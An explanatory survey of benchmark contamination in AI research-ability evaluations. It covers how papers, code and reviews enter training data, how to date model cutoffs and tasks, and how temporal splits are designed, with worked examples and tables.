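# Benchmark contamination and temporal splits in AI evaluations built from public papers, code and reviews

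## How public research material becomes both test and training data

Benchmark contamination occurs when an AI model is exposed, before or during a test, to the test's tasks, their answers or close variants of them. Tests of research ability are especially vulnerable because their tasks usually come from published papers, code repositories and peer reviews, and the companies that train models collect much of the same material as training data. A model can then do well on a research task because it has already read how the research turned out.

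Developers use the scores to judge how capable AI is at software and research work, and some of these judgements are about safety. OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous software engineering as part of its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for managing dangerous capabilities (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) propose their benchmark, *PaperBench*, as a measure for that framework and for similar ones at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

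### Benchmarks, training data and cutoffs

*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a static benchmark as a set of prompts, a set of expected outputs and a function that scores a model's outputs against the expected ones. A static benchmark stays the same after release, which makes results comparable from year to year but also leaves the tasks on the Internet for anyone to copy.

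In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Many developers keep the contents of this text secret, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, gives a full breakdown. Of 5.9 trillion tokens, 76.1% came from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs, 6.9% from code on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 0.9% from papers on the preprint archive arXiv. Academic documents and code made up about a fifth of the total, not counting web pages that discuss them.

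In post-training, developers use much smaller collections of worked examples and graded exercises to make the model follow instructions and reason through problems. Research material is used again here, in a form much closer to a test. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned 20,000 papers into exercises, writing each question from a paper's goal and background and basing ten grading criteria on its method and experiments. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a similar conversion, with up to three exercises per paper. For code, *SWE-World* (2026) adds 16,600 training tasks from the public histories of 3,763 GitHub repositories. A paper that one group picks for a benchmark may therefore already be another group's training exercise. Wang and colleagues used papers for both purposes and separated the two sets only by date, training on computer science papers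 up to December 2025 and testing on papers released after January 2026.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, its training data includes little or no material. A single date is a simplification, because different sources can end at different times. In Olmo 3's data, the web pages run to December 2024 but the arXiv papers only to April 2023. A temporal split divides tasks by date so that a model is tested on material newer than its training data. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark aimed at models with cutoffs of 30 September 2024, draws only on conferences whose proceedings came out after January 2025.

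A task is a pre-cutoff item for a given model if its source became public before the model's training cutoff, and a post-cutoff item if its source became public later. A post-cutoff item for one model can be a pre-cutoff item for the next. A lower score on post-cutoff items, called post-cutoff decay, may mean that the model had memorised some of the older tasks. It may also come from drift, a change in the tasks or their labels that would occur even if no model had seen them, such as when research topics change or reviewers grow stricter.

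### The main kinds of task

Each task has a source document and an answer key. The source document is the public paper, repository, issue or review that the task was made from, and the answer key is whatever the grader compares a response with. Answer keys are much more public for some kinds of task than for others.

Reimplementation tasks give a model a paper and require it to rebuild the paper's method in code. Starace and colleagues chose 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference. They give an AI agent (a model that can run commands and write files on its own) the paper and some clarifications, then run the agent's code on a fresh machine. Another model grades the result against a rubric written with one of the paper's authors. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements. Training on the paper itself should help the agent little, since it is given the paper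 anyway, but training on the authors' own code could help it a lot, and that code is online for almost all of the 20 papers. Starace and colleagues forbid agents to consult this code. They thought the models of early 2025 were too old to have been trained on it, but warned that later models might have been.

Bug-fixing tasks come from a repository's history. The source document is an issue (a bug report or request) together with the code before the repair. The key is the reference fix, or gold patch, which is the change a human programmer made, along with tests that fail before the change and pass after it. SWE-bench, the most widely used family of such tasks, takes its issues from 12 open-source Python projects. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers checked by hand. The key is as public as the source because it is in the project's history and, unless someone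 later rewrites that code, in every subsequent release.

Reviewing tasks start from a submitted paper, and their answer keys vary more than those of other tasks. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) trains models to predict from an anonymised paper whether a conference accepted it, so the answer key is one word. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compares AI reviews with citations, decisions and reviewers' scores. It also tests whether AI reviewers notice errors that the researchers inserted into good papers, and the answer key for this test is not available anywhere before the benchmark's release. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the answer key is a set of human review comments on 78 papers, limited to comments that two expert annotators both found correct, significant and adequately supported.

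Other benchmarks ask a model to predict how an experiment came out. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, asked which had won on more benchmarks, and used the papers' result tables as the answers. *AssayBench* (2026) sets a comparable task in biology using published gene screens, and adds 19 screens from after September 2025 because pretraining data probably includes much of the older literature. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, ran new experiments to produce the answers. They had models propose 288 changes to programs for eight past competitions on Kaggle, a site for data science contests, then trained the altered programs and recorded how the scores changed. The competitions are old and public, but the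 results did not exist before the study. The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, accounted for about half of the variance in outcomes.

In comprehension tasks, such as those in *RPC-Bench* (2026), a model answers questions about a paper's content. The paper is both the source document and the basis for the answer key.

### Routes of exposure

A model can be exposed to benchmark material through the source documents alone. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by the safeguard it defeats, and gives the example of a private clinical genomics benchmark that experts write from published case reports. The benchmark is held out, meaning its owners keep the tasks private so that they cannot enter training data. Even though nobody leaks the tasks, a model may still answer from the case reports, which any web crawl could have picked up.

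The answer to a task can become public separately from the task's text, and often later. For example, developers add a fix to a repository, a conference announces its decisions, or a laboratory finds the gene that answers a forecasting question. Training on the answer can contaminate the test even if no sentence of the task appears in the training data, so a search for overlapping text would miss it.

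A benchmark's own files can also end up in training data. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) collected 566 reports on 91 datasets, including reports that two coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP, were in a training corpus of GitHub code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (models after pretraining only) by letting them keep writing past the end of an answer and comparing what followed with the rest of the test set. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of HumanEval's problems together with their reference solutions, in one case even reproducing the misspelling "examble", while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9.1%.

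Copies and discussions spread this material further. Chen and colleagues separate exact contamination, where a test item appears unchanged in the training data, from syntactic contamination, where it appears reworded or with different punctuation. They acknowledge that researchers dispute whether reworded items should count as contamination. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model's scores to the level of GPT-4. Release notes can also expose details of a test. On one task from Django, a web framework, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 linked the parameter to roughly the right Django release in its reasoning, information that the release notes contain.

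Finally, an agent with a browser or a file system can find the answer while it works, which is called search-time contamination. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that using a recent benchmark does not prevent this. A temporal split addresses only contamination from training data.

### One paper's path

A paper on compressing language models might be posted as a preprint and later submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference with open peer review. For ICLR 2026, the submissions, reviews and decisions are all public on OpenReview, including those for rejected papers, under a licence that permits reuse. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) relies on this openness.

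| Date | What becomes public | What later training data could give away |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Preprint with method and result tables | The key to any outcome-prediction task; answers to comprehension questions |
| June 2025 | The authors' code | A working solution to the reimplementation task |
| November 2025 | Reviews and reviewers' scores | The key to reviewing tasks, and a strong hint of the decision |
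| January 2026 | Acceptance | The key to accept-or-reject tasks |
| April 2026 | A user's bug report, then the fix | The source and the reference fix of a bug-fixing task |
| July 2026 | A benchmark that includes the paper | Task wording, rubric and expected answers |
| From August 2026 | Mirrors, blog posts, training exercises | Any of the above, reworded and without a reliable date |

The training data of a model with a December 2025 cutoff could include the results, the code and the reviews, but not the decision. The model could still predict the decision fairly well from the reviewers' scores. If evaluators dated every task by the benchmark's release in July 2026, they would wrongly treat all of the tasks as new to that model.

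The version of the paper matters too. ICLR authors revise their submissions after the first reviews, and accepted papers later appear in a final layout with the authors' names. Konan and colleagues had to remove the names and final formatting before testing, because a model could use them to infer the decision without having memorized it.

### Which kinds of memory spoil a score

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately induced verbatim memory, the ability to reproduce a text word for word. They pretrained small models (34 to 344 million parameters) on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Up to about 10 copies barely changed the scores, but around 100 raised them to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to the near-zero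 level of uncontaminated models, which showed that the models had memorized solutions without learning the mathematics. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect. Because models this small could not solve the problems without contamination, the experiment is weaker evidence about a strong model that combines a half-remembered solution with real skill.

A model may remember only part of the source material, such as a function's name, the winner of a comparison or the general shape of a fix. OpenAI likens this to students who have seen an exam's questions and answers beforehand and do better even without memorising them. How much a fragment helps depends on the task. One remembered sentence from an abstract can be the entire answer in outcome prediction, but may save only an hour in a reimplementation that takes an expert several days. When OpenAI prompted frontier models for details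 they had not been given, every model it tested recalled such fragments or complete fixes.

General familiarity with a field is not cheating, since a human expert has it too. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas, which raised its accuracy on newer pairs from 51.9% to 77%. The accuracy of the much older GPT-3.5-turbo rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%, and the researchers suspect that GPT-4.1's more recent knowledge of AI research explains part of the difference. Even recognising a particular paper can be harmless. GPT-5.5 recognised many of the papers in a study by Konan and colleagues, but its supposed recall of the decisions was no better than chance after the researchers corrected for its tendency to answer "accept". It also judged the papers it recognised no more accurately than the others.

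*RPC-Bench* argues that partial exposure to a paper does not amount to understanding it. It adds that if memory drove scores on the benchmark, they would rise steadily with newer models, and they do not. The first point is sound, but the second is weak evidence against memorization, because newer models differ from older ones in much besides their training data.

Angulo and colleagues propose the best test for contamination. Prior access counts as contamination when it lets a system reach the score through something other than the capability the score is supposed to measure. A claim about debugging is therefore invalid if the system remembered the reference fix, but not if it had only trained on a lot of text about Django.

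### The arithmetic of inflation

Suppose that a model has memorised 20% of a benchmark's tasks and solves those at a rate of 90%, and that it solves the rest at 40%. Its score is

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50.

Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark but, without memorisation, would have solved the memorised tasks at the same 40% rate as the others. Its uncontaminated score is then 40%, and the inflation is 10 points. In general, if a share *m* of tasks is memorised and the model's success rate is *a* on those and *b* on the others, the inflation is *m*(*a* − *b*). This formula assumes that the memorised tasks would otherwise be as hard as the rest, which may be false if models tend to remember famous papers and much-discussed bugs.

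Weak models gain the most from memorised tasks. If two models have each memorised 20% of the tasks, one that solves the rest at 10% gains 16 points and one that solves them at 80% gains only 2, so a real gap of 70 points shrinks to 56. Unequal exposure is worse because it can reverse a ranking. An uncontaminated model with a true score of 45% would rank below the contaminated model in the earlier example, which scores 50%.

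*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a similar result. The researchers recomputed each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 85.2 to 68.6 and went from first of the four models to last, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. This correction can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved some leaked items unaided. In the imagined case it would give 32%, well below the true 40%. On HumanEval, 96.3% of the items had leaked, so ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could not have kept more than about 3.7 points however well it programs, and its score fell from 100 to 3.66. The correction can also be too lenient, because it catches only items that a model recites in full. The model keeps its credit for items it partly remembers.

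## Finding out when a model's training data ends

To split tasks by date, an evaluator needs a date for the model. Four dates are relevant to what a model may have read: its provider's stated cutoff, the end of its pretraining data, the end of its post-training data, and its release. These dates can be more than half a year apart.

### The dates that providers publish

OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a single cutoff of 30 April 2026. Anthropic publishes two dates for many of its models. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model knows the most and makes the fewest mistakes, and a "training data cutoff". Both are June 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 1 September. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reliable cutoff is August 2025 and the training data cutoff is January 2026, according to Anthropic.

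An evaluator can easily copy the wrong date. The technical documentation gives January 2026 as the end of Sonnet 4.6's training data, but Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025. Box, a cloud storage company that offers the model to its customers, also lists only August 2025 and explains it as the date after which the model gets no new information. An evaluator relying on either page would treat a paper from November 2025 as new to a model that may have trained on it.

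Post-training data often runs later than pretraining data. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, compares the cutoffs that developers state. They range from June 2024 for GPT-4.1 to June 2026 for Anthropic's current models and for the pretraining of xAI's Grok 4.7. Nvidia gives separate dates for Nemotron 3 Ultra, with pretraining data ending in September 2025 and post-training data in May 2026. For Grok 4.6, xAI reports supplemental training on data generated as late as June 2026. Such data may concern much older material, so its date is only the latest that anything the model saw in it could be from. The post-training date matters more for research tasks than for a quiz on current affairs, because developers build post-training exercises directly from papers and repositories.

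The gap can be wider when one company adapts another's model. Meta gives a cutoff of December 2023 for Llama 3.3, but *MADE* (2026), a benchmark built from reports on faulty medical devices, notes that Nvidia post-trained its adaptation, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-49B-v1.5, on data released in July 2025. Synthetic data also makes cutoffs less clear. Anthropic (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 partly on text generated by other models, and a model trained on a newer model's output could pick up facts from after its own cutoff.

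Kadam found no developer-published date for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot or Alibaba's Qwen models. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test in which agents redo the analyses in new biomedical papers, lists developers' dates for three of the four: December 2025 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, January 2026 for Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and September 2025 for Qwen3.8 27B. Both works date from October 2026, so one search presumably missed documents that the other found. Recording which document each date came from, and when it was found, would help explain such differences.

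### Effective cutoffs

People keep citing a paper, explaining it and copying its code for years after it appears. A web crawl that ends in June therefore contains little about papers from the previous month and far more about papers from three years earlier.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured the consequences. They defined a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version of that source that the model matches most closely. To find it, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and computed each model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is low when a model predicts a text well. For a text of *N* tokens it is

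exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model assigned to the *i*-th token. The researchers averaged over the pages and took the month with the lowest perplexity as the effective cutoff.

Three families of models trained only on the Pile, an open dataset whose copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2020, had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text from that same month. The RedPajama models, whose data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, had theirs on text from mid-2019. A search of the training data found two causes. Recent web crawls contained many old copies of pages, so over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Deduplication software also missed pages that differed only slightly, so old versions accumulated while each page of the 2023 copy usually appeared once. Another dataset, FalconRW, excluded Wikipedia's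 site, but a model trained on it still matched Wikipedia as of about January 2020 because other sites had copied the text.

A split date has to come after a model's exposure ends, so the effective cutoff, which marks where exposure is densest, is too early. The RedPajama models were also trained on the 2023 pages, so a test set starting in 2020 would have been full of contaminated tasks. The effective cutoff is more useful for judging the older side of a split. Tasks dated between it and the stated cutoff count as pre-cutoff items even though the training data may contain very little about them, and including many of them makes the effect of memory look smaller than it is.

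### Probing a model with dated facts

Measuring perplexity requires a model's token probabilities, which users of closed models often cannot get, so later studies use the model's answers to questions instead. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) took 1,713 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, about seven per week, and kept only those that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 2. An algorithm then divided the sequence of scores into stretches with different averages, adding a division only where it improved the fit by more than a fixed penalty.

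| Model | Stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0125) | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok 3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |

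Knowledge usually faded before the stated cutoff date, as the work on Wikipedia would suggest, but some of GPT-3.5 Turbo's knowledge extended seven months past it. The models' own answers about their cutoffs were unreliable, and the date gpt-oss-120b gave was almost three years too early.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that two drops in one model may correspond to two phases of training. That may be right for some models, but at least a dozen models from nine developers had their first drop in February 2023, which seems more likely to have a common cause, such as the choice of questions or shared web sources. Refusals make the later drops harder to interpret, because a developer can train a model to decline questions it could have answered. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95.1% of questions after December 2024.

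Multiple-choice questions get around refusals. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as inflation rates, share prices and interest-rate decisions. They measured knowledge only on questions where repeating the previous month's figure would give the wrong answer, plus the interest-rate decisions, which they weighted so that always answering "unchanged" gave no advantage. They placed the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above the midpoint between its 2015–2020 level and chance (about 27%). For a model that scored 83% in those years, the threshold would be 55%.

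Measured by month-end share prices, GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of September 2024. Llama 3.3 70B's ended in the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff and more than two years before its last drop on the news questions. One model can have two very different measured cutoffs, probably because news stories appear on the web far more often than month-end share prices. Neither study covers the frontier models of 2026 or tests knowledge of papers or code.

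A failed probe is weak evidence that a model's training data ended before the event in question. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), only the later of 12 models released between 2022 and 2026 could name specific challenges from Hackergame, a hacking contest that a Chinese university has run every year since 2014. The earlier models had therefore missed or forgotten material from well before their cutoffs. Small models also remember less than large ones. On the news questions, Gemma 3 27B kept a good part of its knowledge until May 2024 and the 4B version only until January, though Google states an August 2024 cutoff for both. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), no model's answers about 18 recurring events consistently implied a single year.

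Correct answers about unpredictable events are much stronger evidence than wrong ones, provided there are enough of them to rule out guessing. Probes can therefore justify moving a model's cutoff date later, but rarely earlier. Qian and colleagues are more permissive and would start the test period after the measured end of the model's knowledge plus a margin, which could add more than two usable years for Llama 3.3. The extra time is useful in finance, where short test periods cannot separate skill from luck. But a model that scores at chance on monthly share prices may still contain information about a famous paper from the same month.

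Asking a model what it knows works badly too. GPT-5 chose the right answer for 75% of the facts that it labelled as unknown but that fell within the period its training data covers. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) relied on this method, discarding 12 of 20 news events because GPT-4o-mini labelled them as known. That may have done little harm, since the related GPT-4o scored only 37% on facts it labelled as unknown, against 32% on facts from after its training data ends. Telling a model to answer as if it were living at an earlier date doesn't help either. With that instruction, GPT-5 labelled 1% of the answers as already known instead of 39%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%.

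### Choosing a date

The simplest rule is to trust the stated cutoff date. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses this rule to select its models but calls it "a selection criterion, not proof" that post-training added nothing later. *BioStudyBench* takes the latest date stated for any of its eight models, June 2026, and admits only papers that first appeared after it. This protects against an error of a few months in one of the earlier dates, but not against an error in the latest one.

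A safety margin covers some of these errors, but nobody has established how long it should be. A margin of one month would have been roughly enough for Grok 3, while GPT-3.5 Turbo would have required seven months. An evaluator who knew only the pretraining date of Nemotron 3 Ultra would need eight. Margins that long often extend past the model's release, and the time after release gives no extra protection because a finished model cannot have trained on later text.

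A model's release date is the safest limit on when its training data ends, but using it discards tasks that the model has probably never seen. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models in *BioStudyBench*, in September 2026. Using only papers published after that release would have removed those from July and August, which made up three quarters of the 2,131 papers on the benchmark's shortlist. The release date must also be that of the exact version tested. Pęzik and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3-0324 as released on 27 December 2024, but that is the date of the original DeepSeek-V3. The version they tested came out in March 2025.

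An evaluator can keep a copy of an open-weight model and be sure it stays the same, but a company that hosts a model can start serving a newer one under the old name. According to *AI Model Tracker*, an unofficial log, Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March 2026 and redirected its name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. According to the same log, OpenAI retired several GPT-4 versions that month and redirected requests for them to GPT-4.1. One of these was gpt-4-0314, from March 2023, so even a name with a date in it can lead to a different model. Qian and colleagues left out one model because they could not verify which version the service was running. Evaluators can reduce the risk by logging the version identifier and date of every run, and by repeating a few dated probes whenever they add new results to old ones.

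Open training data, such as Olmo 3's, gives the most reliable answer, because anyone can look up when each source ends. The post-training data has to be open as well, and a crawl's date can differ from the dates of the text in it. The main drawback is that the answer applies only to the open model, while most safety decisions concern closed ones. Researchers have also trained models only on text from before a fixed date, but those that Qian and colleagues tested had at most about 1.5 billion parameters and scored near chance on facts from both before and after their cutoffs.

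### A worked example

Anthropic gives February 2025 as Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge cutoff and July 2025 as the end of its training data. Epoch AI's *Claude Haiku 4.5* page lists the model's release date as 15 October 2025. Suppose a benchmark has five tasks, and each task's source document and answer key became public on the same day. The table shows which tasks each rule would admit as post-cutoff items.

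| Task became public | After reliable cutoff | After end of training data | With a two-month margin | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | no | no | no | no |
| 10 April 2025 | yes | no | no | no |
| 12 August 2025 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 6 October 2025 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 12 November 2025 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The April task has the highest risk of contamination. InfoQ (2025), a software news site, reports that Anthropic combined public internet data through February 2025 with material from third parties, paid contractors, consenting users and the company itself. The public web data could not have included a preprint from April, but a user could have pasted it into a conversation, or a contractor could have written an exercise from it. The August task is safe if the July date is right, and the October task is safe even if that date is two months too early.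 Only the November task is safe regardless of what the training data contained, as long as the model name still refers to the model released in October.

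## Dating the tasks and choosing where to split them

A temporal split needs a date for every task as well as for the model. A task's date should be the first day anyone could have read something that gives the answer away, which is often not the date printed on the source document.

### What counts as the first appearance

The right date depends on the answer key, so one paper can supply tasks with several different dates.

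| Task | Date to use | Tempting wrong date | Effect of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict which method won | First preprint version that reports the result | Conference date | Old task looks new |
| Rebuild a paper's method | First release of working code, by anyone | Date of the paper, if the code came later | New task looks old |
| Fix a bug | First public patch or commit with the fix | Date of the bug report | New task looks old |
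| Fix a bug | First public patch or commit with the fix | Date of the next software release | Old task looks new |
| Predict acceptance | Release of the reviews, which hint strongly at the decision | Date of the decision | Old task looks new |

Suppose a model's training data ends in December 2023, and a paper appears as a preprint in October 2023 and at a conference in August 2024. An evaluator who uses the conference date will treat the paper's results as new, although the model may have trained on them. Bug reports often lead to the opposite mistake. If a user reports a bug in March, the model's training data ends in June and a programmer publishes the fix in September, the report date makes the task look old, although the training data could not have contained the fix.

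Both mistakes hide contamination. Suppose exposure adds 10 points to a model's score, and 20% of the tasks in each group belong in the other. The supposedly old tasks then gain 8 points on average from exposure and the supposedly new ones gain 2, so a real difference of 10 points looks like 6.

Dates in code repositories need extra care. Git, which records the history of most repositories, takes a commit's date from the programmer's computer, and a team can work in private for months before publishing anything. A user may also post a working patch in a bug's discussion weeks before the maintainers adopt it, and a new repository can contain much older code.

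### Finding earlier versions of a paper

Zhao, Cao and Ling (2026), in *Where Research Ideation Begins*, apply the rule of earliest appearance to a benchmark called ActLim-Bench. A model reads a paper and has to name a weakness that later research addressed. Zhao and colleagues date each paper by its first arXiv version if it has one, and otherwise by its publication at a conference or in a journal. If a paper has both a preprint and a final version, they merge the two and keep the earlier date. They removed 3,417 duplicate papers by matching identifiers and titles, then searched for nearly identical abstracts and removed another 1,286 that the matching had missed.

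For papers without a preprint, the publication date is suitable for the language-processing conferences in this benchmark, which usually keep submissions private. That date would be months too late for ICLR papers, because ICLR puts anonymous submissions online in the autumn before the conference.

In ActLim-Bench, the answer comes from a later paper that cites the first one and sets out to improve its weak method. Dating the task by the first paper is therefore stricter than necessary, since training data that ended between the two papers could include the weak method but not the later paper. This excludes some usable tasks but does not let contaminated ones in.

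Filters can miss earlier versions of a paper. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tested whether models could pick a paper's author out of five candidates from the title and abstract alone. They collected about 25,000 papers dated from January 2024 to October 2025 and removed any whose title or abstract closely resembled an arXiv preprint from before 2024. They then searched the web for 200 of the remaining papers, chosen at random, and found that one (0.5%) had an earlier version the filter had missed.

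The audit's result of one paper in 200 is reassuring but imprecise. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from almost zero to about 2.8%, or about 330 of the more than 12,000 papers that Gloire and Mitra analysed. Finding none in an audit of about 370 papers would have lowered the upper limit to 1%. The description of the audit also mentions only versions from before 2023, whereas the filter covered preprints up to the end of that year. Unless this is a mistake in the description, the audit did not count versions that authors posted outside arXiv during 2023.

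The models' training cutoffs are less certain in this study than the dates of the papers. Gloire and Mitra give a documented 2023 cutoff for both of their models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B, but according to Zhao and colleagues, Alibaba publishes no cutoffs for its Qwen models. If Qwen2.5's training data ran into 2024, it could include some of the test papers and their authors' names. The two models scored almost the same, at 42% and 40% against 11% for human researchers, so any such exposure probably did not produce the main result.

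### Which version the model should read

An evaluator can date a paper correctly and still give the model text that was written later. arXiv lists the date of a paper's first submission, but the paper's main page shows the abstract from the latest revision. A benchmark could therefore date a paper July 2024 and show the model wording from 2025. To avoid this, the evaluator has to store the text of the version that matches the date.

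Reviewing tasks have the worst version problem, because the public often cannot download the version that human reviewers judged. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) examined ICLR 2026, which received 19,814 submissions. For that conference, OpenReview shows a paper's revision history only to its authors and the organisers. The public PDF of an accepted paper is the final version, which the authors prepared after reading the reviews. Alharbi searched the Internet Archive for copies saved during the review period and recovered the reviewed versions of only 16 accepted papers. Passages that the reviewers had quoted by line number helped confirm that these were the right versions.

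For rejected papers, Alharbi treats the public PDF as the version the reviewers saw. This is only roughly true because ICLR authors revise their papers after the first reviews, so the last public copy may already address some of the criticisms.

The mismatch distorts both kinds of reviewing test. If the answer key is the reviewers' scores, a model may rate accepted papers highly because it reads improved versions of them, and so appear to agree with the reviewers. If the key is the reviewers' criticisms, the model loses credit for missing faults that the authors have since corrected. The final version also carries the conference's name in its page headers, which Alharbi cropped.

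The mismatch probably did little harm in Alharbi's experiment, because the two open models tested barely distinguished good papers from bad ones, so a polished copy would help them little. They scored 165 papers, and their average scores for every group of papers fell between 7.0 and 8.1, while human averages ranged from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances. A polished copy could help a more discerning model a lot.

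An evaluator who plans ahead can avoid the problem by downloading every submission as soon as it becomes public. For past conferences, the arXiv version closest to the submission deadline is a reasonable substitute, though not every paper has one. Using only rejected papers would match the text to the reviews better, but then the test could not measure whether a model recognises good work.

Alharbi regards the papers as unseen because the submission deadline, September 2025, came after both models' training data ended. But a deadline doesn't reliably show when a paper first appeared, because authors often resubmit rejected work. A paper that ICLR rejected in early 2025, for example, had been on OpenReview since autumn 2024. The reviewers' scores for 2026 appeared only in November 2025, a year after one of the models, Pixtral-Large-Instruct-2411, was released, so that model cannot have memorised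 them.

### One date, many dates or a moving date

A single fixed split date gives every model the same test, so the scores are easy to compare. The date has to be later than every model's training data, and a newer model may not meet that condition. Wen and colleagues split their tasks at 1 June 2024 and left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because its training cutoff was five months later.

Using a separate split date for each model keeps more tasks in use, but it requires knowing each model's cutoff. Zhao and colleagues looked up dates for six general-purpose models and found published cutoffs for only two, Claude 3 Opus (August 2023) and GPT-4 Turbo (December 2023). A model's release date can replace a missing cutoff, but this leaves fewer tasks to test on. Their test set was papers from 2024 and 2025. By release date, Gemini 1.0 Ultra could be tested on papers from March 2024 onwards, but the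 two Qwen3 models only on papers from May 2025 onwards. Few tasks would remain for Qwen3, because the benchmark was built in November 2025 and a paper needs time to attract a follow-up.

This matters for their main result because they trained their system from Qwen3-8B. The trained system scored 0.452 on a scale from 0 to 1 for recovering the weaknesses that later papers addressed, while the best untrained model scored 0.262. Qwen3-8B scored only 0.204 before training, so exposure alone gave it no visible advantage. But the training may have made it better at using whatever it remembered.

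Giving each model its own split date also means that different models answer different questions, and one model's set may be harder than another's. An evaluator can report two scores for each model, one on all the tasks that are new to it and one on the smaller set that is new to every model. Only the second score is suitable for a ranking, because it compares the models on the same tasks.

A rolling window moves the date forward in steps. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses one in IdeaForecastBench. The benchmark has 624 episodes, one for each of 52 machine learning topics at each monthly cutoff from 1 July 2024 to 1 June 2025. In each episode, the model uses the topic's papers from between April 2024 and the cutoff to propose up to five research ideas. Another model then judges whether papers from the next few months carried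 out those ideas. For the 1 July 2024 cutoff, these target papers run from 2 July to 31 October.

The moving date controls what the evaluator shows the model, but the model may already have trained on the target papers, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4.1, with its stated cutoff of June 2024, should not have trained on any of them, but a newer model could have trained on them all. Qwen3.5-9B, the newest of the four models tested, had the lowest success rate with all five ways of presenting the earlier papers, according to the study's main judge. Its more recent training data brought no obvious benefit, though the models differ in too many other ways to rule one out. Li and colleagues recommend a stronger design, recording the forecasts before the target papers exist.

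### Splits for systems with further training

Researchers who fine-tune a model for the task need three groups of tasks: one for training, one (the validation set) for choosing settings, and one for a single final test. *RATIO* (Sharon and Hope, 2026), a benchmark for search models, orders these groups by time. Given a sentence that states a problem, for example, a model has to find the sentence in the same paper that responds to it. The training pairs come from papers published between 2015 and September 2025, the validation pairs from October to December 2025, and the test pairs from January to 5 May 2026.

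Sharon and Hope did not end the training period earlier because the later groups would then have started earlier too, and would have overlapped with what the models had probably read in pretraining. A validation set covering all of 2025 would have been needlessly large, and a shorter test period would have left too few examples of the rarest task, in which a model looks for a more general version of a statement. All the test papers were published after the release of every model in the study, but a few may have been public earlier as preprints.

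In pilot experiments, splits that ignored time gave substantially higher scores. Sharon and Hope consider this consistent with exposure during pretraining. One would also expect higher scores if papers from the same year, on the same topics and by the same groups, ended up in both training and test sets. The comparison supports splitting by date but does not show how much of the gain came from memorization.

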